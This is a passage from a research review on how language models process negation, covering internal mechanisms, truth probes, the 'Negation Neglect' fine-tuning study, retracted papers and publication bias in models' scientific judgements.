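The last column of the table is stronger evidence. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers let attention heads read only the current word and a content-free marker at the start of the prompt. The later layers still ran, but they couldn't bring in more information from words like "amphibian". In every model, accuracy rose on the negated prompts and stayed almost the same on the affirmative ones. Late attention heads therefore seem to work against the negation by promoting "frog" because it goes with "amphibian".

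The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Zhou and colleagues picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention isn't the only cause of the errors.

The shortcut seems to form early in OLMo-2's training. Across versions of the model saved during training, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply and then recovered to around 50%. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50% throughout.

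A model that responds too weakly to a negation may be easier to fix than one that ignores the "not", but it is no more useful to someone who relies on its answers. A shift in the right direction also doesn't show that the model has worked out which possibilities the negated sentence leaves open.

#### What the model puts in place of the negated concept

A model could process "not a gas" by suppressing words related to gases, or by building up a representation of the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues found signs of both in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly whether "not" came before "gas" from the internal state at "gas". Around layer 14, attention heads carried the combined information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

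The researchers interpreted what these heads carried by converting it into scores for words. The heads promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for places not near the ocean. Another language model found related words among the ten most promoted in over 80% of examples, and words for the original concept among the most suppressed in over 30%. The 80% figure is based on a lenient test, because a single related word in any of nine layers was enough.

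This way of handling negation could cause errors with scientific claims. "Not a gas" has a few familiar alternatives, but "does not reduce mortality" covers both no effect and an increase. A model that replaced it with the most familiar alternative, "increases mortality", would judge the opposite claim instead of the negation. Zhou and colleagues didn't test sentences of this kind.

### Adding and removing a negation

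If a model represents negation separately from the rest of a sentence, it should be possible to add or remove the negation by changing the internal state. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tried this with six instruction-trained models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 150 pairs of sentences in each of four languages, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence with "not". They subtracted the internal state for the affirmative sentence from the state for the negated one and averaged the differences, which gave a "negation direction" d. Then, while the model translated a new sentence, they changed its internal state h:

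h′ = h + αd

A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one. Either change counted as a success only if the rest of the meaning stayed the same. When the direction came from the same language as the sentence, adding a negation worked in 60% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and language, and removing one worked in 74.5% to 100%. Random directions almost never worked.

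The direction from English sentences also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese, though less reliably in some models. In the three models tested further, it succeeded at least 85% of the time on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. These languages mark negation very differently, so the direction can't represent only the English word "not". It could also affect words like "unwilling", which are negative without a separate "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a Chinese negation with such a word, and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them, for example from "unwilling" to "want".

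The intervention is better evidence of a distinct representation than sensitivity is, because it produced a clear denial instead of just a less confident answer. But translation only requires preserving the negation, so a model can translate "Insulin does not lower blood sugar" perfectly and still accept it as true. Researchers could test whether the negation direction also affects the model's judgments of truth by adding it to a claim that the model accepts and checking whether the model then rejects the claim.

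### Comparing the polarity of a claim and a text

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied how models compare a claim with a supplied text. They propose that a model first checks whether the two describe the same event, and lets polarity affect its answer only if they do. As a formula:

r = m × p(text) × p(claim)

Here m is 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't, and each p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The answer is "true" if r is +1, "false" if −1 and "unknown" if 0. Suppose the text is "John did not visit PlaceA". Then "John visited PlaceA" gives −1, "John did not visit PlaceA" gives +1, and "John visited PlaceB" gives 0.

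Three of seven open models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B, behaved this way at least 85% of the time on each test. The other four got less than 60% right when the events didn't match. In texts with several events, adding or removing "not" in the relevant event changed Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one.

#### Testing the hypothesis inside the models

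The researchers then looked inside Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini for parts of the internal state that play the same role as each term in the formula. Their method learns a small set of directions, copies the values along them from one prompt to another, and checks whether the answer changes as the formula predicts. The answer changed as predicted over 99% of the time for the term that represents whether the two polarities agree, even in the hardest of the checks with matching events. At the end of the claim, it did so 88% to 91% of the time for the term that represents whether the events match.

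Both parts were needed to produce a verdict. When the events didn't match, so the answer should have been "unknown", copying in both parts gave the intended "true" or "false" 62.8% to 98.5% of the time, compared with at most 12.5% when only one was copied in.

It is less clear whether the first part compares polarities. When the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the claim is true, so this part may just store whether the claim is true. The researchers checked by copying it from prompts in which the events didn't match. The answer usually changed, even when the copied value should have left it the same. The models behave as if they compare polarities, but the experiment hasn't isolated a comparison that they make for any two sentences.

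The method learned its directions from sentences with "did not", but those directions also worked for "never", "it is not the case that" and "failed to". "Failed to" contains no negation word, so the models weren't just detecting the word "not".

#### Natural text

The models did worse on ordinary writing. The researchers tested them on 155 groups of four items from an existing collection. In each group, the text and the claim each appear with and without a negation. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the items right, but it got all four right in only 54.8% of the groups. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%.

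Doan and colleagues suggest that matching events may be the harder step in natural text. Matching would be harder still in medicine, where a model has to decide whether a finding about ventilated patients bears on a claim about all Covid-19 patients. A model could get this wrong and still handle negation perfectly. The formula also misses some denials, such as "No one visited PlaceA", which contradicts "John visited PlaceA". The formula treats these as different events and returns "unknown".

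### Reading truth from the internal state

A model that handles negation should represent "Paris is not in Australia" as true, even though Paris isn't associated with Australia. Researchers look for such a representation with a probe, a simple classifier meant to predict from a model's internal state whether a statement is true.

#### Finding truth without labels

Most probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues replaced the labels with complementarity, in a method called contrast-consistent search. The model reads each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and training penalises the probe if the probabilities it gives the two versions don't add up to one:

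consistency penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

A second penalty, described earlier, stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average internal state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". Without this subtraction, the probe could keep both penalties low by detecting only whether the last word was "Yes" or "No".

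Across five models from 2022 or earlier, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When a misleading prompt included wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sets out the main objection, which is that the probe may find something other than knowledge. A representation of truth must be consistent, but many other features are consistent too. For example, a probe might detect which answer most people would give. "Yes" and "No" can't both be the popular answer, so the probe's probabilities add up to one and both penalties are zero, but it will be wrong whenever most people are.

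The method also can't determine which of its two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies using whichever labelling scored better. Their pairs differ in the answer, "Yes" or "No", so they don't show what happens when the "not" is inside the claim.

#### Do truth probes survive negation?

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. They measured how often a probe scores a true statement higher than a false one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but close to 0% on negated ones, where they almost always scored the false statement higher. A probe would do this if it detected only whether the city and the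 country belong together. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked well on both.

This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. According to Poulis and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes fail on negated statements, while Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that truth needs two directions, one of which reverses under negation. The two directions are about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues examined, but the one that stays the same under negation dominates in later layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) instead proposes that success depends mainly on the model, and compares models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. However, it counts any result above 50% as success, and a probe can reach that while still making many errors.

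A probe that works on negated claims may still be unreliable for untested hypotheses. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with only two labels often confidently classify statements that are neither true nor false as one or the other. Such a probe could therefore label a claim about a new drug true and its negation false, or the reverse, when the evidence supports neither.

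#### When the probe and the answer disagree

Laubrock compared probes with models' own answers on 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and a false counterpart. In all six base models, a probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The table shows how well the models' answers separated them, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The score is d′, where 0 is chance and 4.54 is the maximum here. A negative score means the model tends to rank false statements above true ones.

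| Model | Base model | Finished assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |

The Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable. Qwen3 got a perfect score, even though a Qwen3 base model of similar size completed only 55.7% of the negated prompts correctly in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Finding a word to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" is evidently a different task from judging a finished statement, so failing to complete such prompts is weak evidence that a model can't judge negated statements.

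The probes' perfect scores don't establish Laubrock's conclusion that the weaker base models had combined the fact with the negation but didn't use the result in their answers. The probes were trained only on negated statements, and a statement like "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true exactly when the city and the country don't match. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting whether they match and reversing the answer, even if the model hadn't represented the "not" at all. A better test would be to train the probe on a mix of affirmative and negated statements.

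Laubrock's other results suggest that, in at least two models, training changed what the internal state contained as well as how the model used it. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on affirmative statements tended to rank negated ones the wrong way round, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. After the first stage of assistant training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, the values rose to +0.69 and +3.05.

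Laubrock copied internal states from the trained models into the base models to find where the improvement arose. In OLMo 2, copying only the states for the statement's words at layer 12 closed 82% of the gap between the base and trained models' answers. The base model's remaining layers could use the negation once the statement's representation included it. In Apertus, copying the states for the statement's words never closed more than 23% of the gap, but copying the states for the words after the statement closed 96% of it at layer 10. Similar improvements in the two models' answers therefore came from changes in different places.

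## How training and the scientific literature affect negated claims

Assistant training changed how some models judged negated statements. Models also get most of their information about drugs and diseases from training. Some training texts deny a claim, and a model that handles "not" well in a prompt may still learn the wrong thing from them. The scientific literature also reports successes more often than failures, which could bias a model toward predicting that treatments work.

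### Learning a claim from documents that deny it

In *Negation Neglect*, a paper from May 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues trained models on documents about six fabricated claims. One was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers generated varied documents that describe the claim as true.
2. They added several sentences before and after each document, stating that the story is false and that nobody should believe it.
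3. They fine-tuned a model on these documents, which means continuing a finished model's training on new text. Each claim had its own copy of the model.
4. They asked each copy 50 questions of four kinds about its claim, some of them designed to show whether the model was only parroting the documents. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model. Its belief rates, averaged over the six claims, were:

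| What the model received | Belief rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without denials | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with denials | 88.6% |
| The documents with denials in its prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The denials had almost no effect in training, although the same model mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its context. Belief was about as high even when a denial came directly before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen3.5 model showed the same effect. Training on documents that labelled a claim as fiction or gave it a 3% probability still raised the smaller Qwen model's belief rate from 12% to more than 97%.

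Two changes to the documents reduced the belief rate. Adding what really happened, such as the name of the actual winner, lowered it to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked much better, with belief rates of 0% and 7% for the two claims tested. The 7% was for an invented man who "is not a dentist". The model denied that he was a dentist when asked open-ended questions, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a gap in a sentence about him.

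### Why the denial fails to register

A model can learn to predict the documents without believing the claim, even though most of their sentences assert it. Mayne and colleagues showed this with the smaller Qwen model and the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained the model on the documents together with 150 questions whose answers did not support the claim. The model learned to reject the claim, and it predicted the text of the documents just as well as a model trained without the questions. But when the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief quickly returned.

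They conclude that training has a bias towards solutions in which the claim is true. They call this a partial explanation because it doesn't explain where the bias comes from. A short experiment outside the paper may help explain that. The prompt already contained a paragraph describing the claim, and the model was not trained to predict that paragraph. Training on the documents then produced no belief in the claim. Perhaps training normally stores the claim in the model because this makes the rest of the document easier to predict, which is unnecessary when the prompt already supplies the claim.

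Readers of the paper raised several objections, mostly about whether the result extends beyond fine-tuning:

- Models have read a great deal about Harry Potter without concluding that he is real. If they ignored such context throughout their training, they should confuse fiction with fact much more often. The researchers replied that many other documents make clear that Harry Potter is fictional, so this example can't separate the effects.
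- The experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Varying the size of that set made little difference, but the researchers did not train all of a model's parameters. A lower learning rate and more varied documents might also change the result.
- Ordinary texts rarely surround a story with repeated denials, so models may never have learned how to treat them. The researchers found this plausible, but a small attempt to teach models the format had mixed or negative results.
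- People also tend to believe statements they have heard often. The researchers replied that explicit warnings seem to cancel this effect in people, although they were unsure about the long term.

The models learned denials worded as "X is not Y" much better than those worded as "The following is false: X is Y". Another reader considered whether a rational learner might become more suspicious after reading many denials of something it had never thought about, such as a politician's vehement denials of an affair. But that effect would apply equally to both wordings, so it would not explain the difference.

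### Refuted findings and retracted papers

The wording results suggest that a model would learn some refutations in medicine better than others. A trial report that states "Drug X did not reduce mortality" puts the denial in the same sentence as the claim. A retraction notice is usually separate from the paper, whose abstract still states that the drug reduced mortality. A model trained on both kinds of text could learn the trial's negative result correctly but retain the retracted finding. This is an inference from experiments with fabricated claims about subjects such as sport and history. No controlled version with biomedical hypotheses appears to exist.

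Retracted papers provide a rough natural test. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) took 61 claims from retracted articles. They excluded articles retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, since the findings in those could still be sound. They then asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true, and about two-thirds of the answers were "yes" or otherwise positive.

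Negation Neglect could produce this result, but so could simpler causes. A retracted paper may have circulated for years, along with news reports that repeated its finding without any warning. Some retractions may have come after the model's training data ended in October 2023. A retracted claim can also still be true. The researchers did not ask the model about the negated claims, so a general tendency to answer "yes" could have contributed.

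*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) limited these timing problems by testing three open-weight models on 161 prominent articles, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given the titles and abstracts, GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models wrongly called only about 0.1% of other articles retracted, so they had learned something about the retractions.

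The low percentages may understate what the models had learned. The prompt instructed them to answer from the title and abstract, and many replies stated that the text gave no sign of a retraction. The comparison set accidentally included three articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the models received the full text of these articles, they identified the retraction in eight of nine cases.

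Mayne and colleagues also ran some rough, unpublished tests with retracted papers. In some cases, a model repeated a paper's finding when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. A model can evidently store a retraction without applying it to the claim, so someone who asks only whether a drug works could get the retracted finding.

### How rarely models propose null hypotheses

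Negative findings can also be missing from what models write. In the study by Bao and colleagues, models were even less likely than human authors to propose that an expected effect is absent. This result comes from an automatic comparison of hypotheses, not from the ratings of the 6,749 scientists who took part in the study.

The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract each paper's main hypotheses and the puzzle it addressed from 121,640 preprints. The study's 26 models, including o3-mini, then proposed as many hypotheses for each puzzle as the paper had. A classifier checked whether each hypothesis was a null, meaning that it predicted no effect, relationship or difference. A null counted only if the author actually expected it, as in "bilingualism has no effect on executive-function performance once socioeconomic status is controlled", so the formal null hypothesis that accompanies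 every significance test was excluded.

Human authors proposed at least one null hypothesis in 0.8% of all papers. The table compares them with some of the models in a random sample of 10,000 papers:

| Source | Papers with a null hypothesis, per 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Human authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 |
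| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 2 |
| o3 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 1 |

The classifier's errors matter with numbers this small. It was 99.5% accurate on a set of sentences written by o3-mini, half of them null hypotheses. A 0.5% error rate would mean 50 mistakes in 10,000 papers, about half the human total. But the classifier flagged only one of o3-mini's 10,000 responses, so its false alarm rate must be much lower than 0.5%, at least in text written by models.

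Missed null hypotheses are harder to rule out. The classifier relies on typical words and phrases, so it might overlook a null hypothesis that is worded unusually. Retraining it with null statements from real papers gave the same results, but the original classifier had selected those statements, so the check couldn't reveal null hypotheses that the original had missed.

The comparison may also be unfair to the models. The prompt asked for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, and null results are harder to publish. The human authors often knew their preliminary results, and may have adjusted their hypotheses to fit them. Giving the models each paper's introduction did not close the gap, but an introduction can't replace knowledge of unpublished results.

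Bao and colleagues suggest that models learned their reluctance to propose null hypotheses from a literature that favours positive findings. Training models to be helpful assistants could also cause it. Compared with its base model, the assistant version proposed 71% fewer null hypotheses for Qwen3-4B and 91% fewer for Ministral-3B, but 3% more for OLMo-3-7B. The researchers see no consistent pattern. Three model families are too few to settle the matter, but the two large drops are a reason not to dismiss assistant training as a cause.

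#### Proposing is different from judging

A pharmacologist who believes that a new drug leaves most genes unaffected will probably still propose, when asked for a hypothesis, that it affects a particular gene. That hypothesis is more interesting than "The drug does not affect gene G" for a gene picked at random, but less likely to be true. How often someone proposes a kind of hypothesis is therefore weak evidence of how probable they think it is.

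Scientists rarely predict a null result, but they often report one. Using the same classifier, Bao and colleagues found at least one null statement in about 26% of medical abstracts published from 2010 to 2025. Some of these statements may only be reporting conventions, but the abstracts still give a model trained on them many sentences reporting that a treatment made no difference. The model has therefore had plenty of opportunity to learn what such sentences mean, even if it seldom proposes a null hypothesis.

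A more direct test would be to give models the null hypotheses that scientists proposed and ask how likely each is to be true. If the models judged these as accurately as other hypotheses, the shortage of null hypotheses among their own proposals would reflect how they generate hypotheses rather than how they estimate their likelihood.

### Does publication bias teach models to expect success?

Researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that models trained on this literature will overestimate how often experiments succeed. Lee cites, for example, a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the outcome. Different choices of hypothesis may explain part of this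 gap.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, defines a "null result gap" for a field:

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful and takes a replication rate of 36% from a project that repeated 100 studies. The gap between the two is 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates of the gap for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan also estimates that automated research systems could amplify the bias by a factor of 2.18, but this figure is the product of three assumed multipliers.

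Neither paper tests whether models have learned the bias. A model's estimate of the chance that a new drug will work need not match the share of positive papers, because its training data also includes text about publication bias and failed drugs. A model may also have learned the well-known figure, cited by Lee, that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials fail to reach approval.

#### The proposed experiment

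Lee proposes an experiment but reports no results. A tester would select 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, give models only the information available when each trial began, and ask for its probability of success. Lee expects the models to overestimate this probability for trials that failed.

A test for excessive optimism should compare the model's average predicted probability with the share of trials that succeeded. If the model predicts 60% on average and 40% succeed, it is too optimistic. AUC, one of Lee's main measures, can't detect this because it only measures how well a model ranks successful trials above failed ones. Adding 20 percentage points to every probability wouldn't change the AUC, as long as none went over 100%. High probabilities for failed trials aren't proof of bias either, since three in ten of the trials that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70%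 chance will fail.

Another difficulty is that a model's training data may include the results of completed trials. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which examines forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials will be completed, checks whether each outcome came before or after the model's training cutoff and compares models with different cutoffs. Lee's test would need a similar precaution, since a model that has learned from its training data that a trial failed will give that trial a low probability of success, regardless of how it would rate new trials.

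#### Indirect evidence

The existing evidence is mixed. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues that used models in place of human participants in psychology experiments. The models often produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. This is consistent with a bias toward positive results, but simulated participants may also respond more uniformly than real ones, which makes small effects easier to detect.

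The tests of scientific judgement described earlier also gave conflicting results. The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested rejected too few medical hypotheses, whereas Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were too sceptical on the biology benchmark by Hinks. If publication bias made all models expect success, these two should have been too credulous, unless something else in their training outweighed the bias.

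### Expecting an effect or misreading "not"

An expectation of positive results could look like a problem with negation. Suppose a model tends to treat drugs as effective, so it accepts 90% of true claims that a drug has an effect, but also 50% of false ones. It handles "not" perfectly, always giving a claim and its negation opposite verdicts. For comparison, two other hypothetical models each judge 90% of affirmative claims correctly. One judges negated claims as if the "not" were missing, and the other rejects 90% of negated claims regardless of what they deny.

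The table shows how often each would be right:

| Model | "X works" (true) | "X does not work" (false) | "X works" (false) | "X does not work" (true) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects drugs to work | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Overlooks "not" | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Rejects negated claims | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

A tester who collected real positive and negative findings would see only the first and last columns. All three models would do much worse on the negated claims, so the first model would seem to have trouble with "not" although it has none. The middle columns distinguish the causes, because only the first model does badly on false claims that a drug works, and only the second accepts most false denials.

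The first model always gives opposite verdicts on a claim and its negation, so it gets either both right or both wrong. On a test with complete pairs and equal numbers of true and false originals, it gets 70% of the affirmative claims and 70% of the negated claims right. Its expectation lowers both scores equally, so lower accuracy on the negated half of such a test must have another cause.

Real models show the third pattern on a subject where publication bias can't explain it. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost all the negated statements about cities and countries that Laubrock tested, an extreme bias towards rejection (c = 2.6 and 3.0).

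Changing the wording would provide a further check, because a sentence can report no effect without a negation cue:

| | Affirmative wording | Negated wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect | "Drug X changes mortality" | "Mortality does not stay the same with drug X" |
| No effect | "Mortality stays the same with drug X" | "Drug X does not change mortality" |

A model biased toward claims that report effects should wrongly reject true sentences in the bottom row, both those with "not" and those without it. Trouble with negation should instead cause more errors in the right-hand column, whether the sentence reports an effect or denies one.
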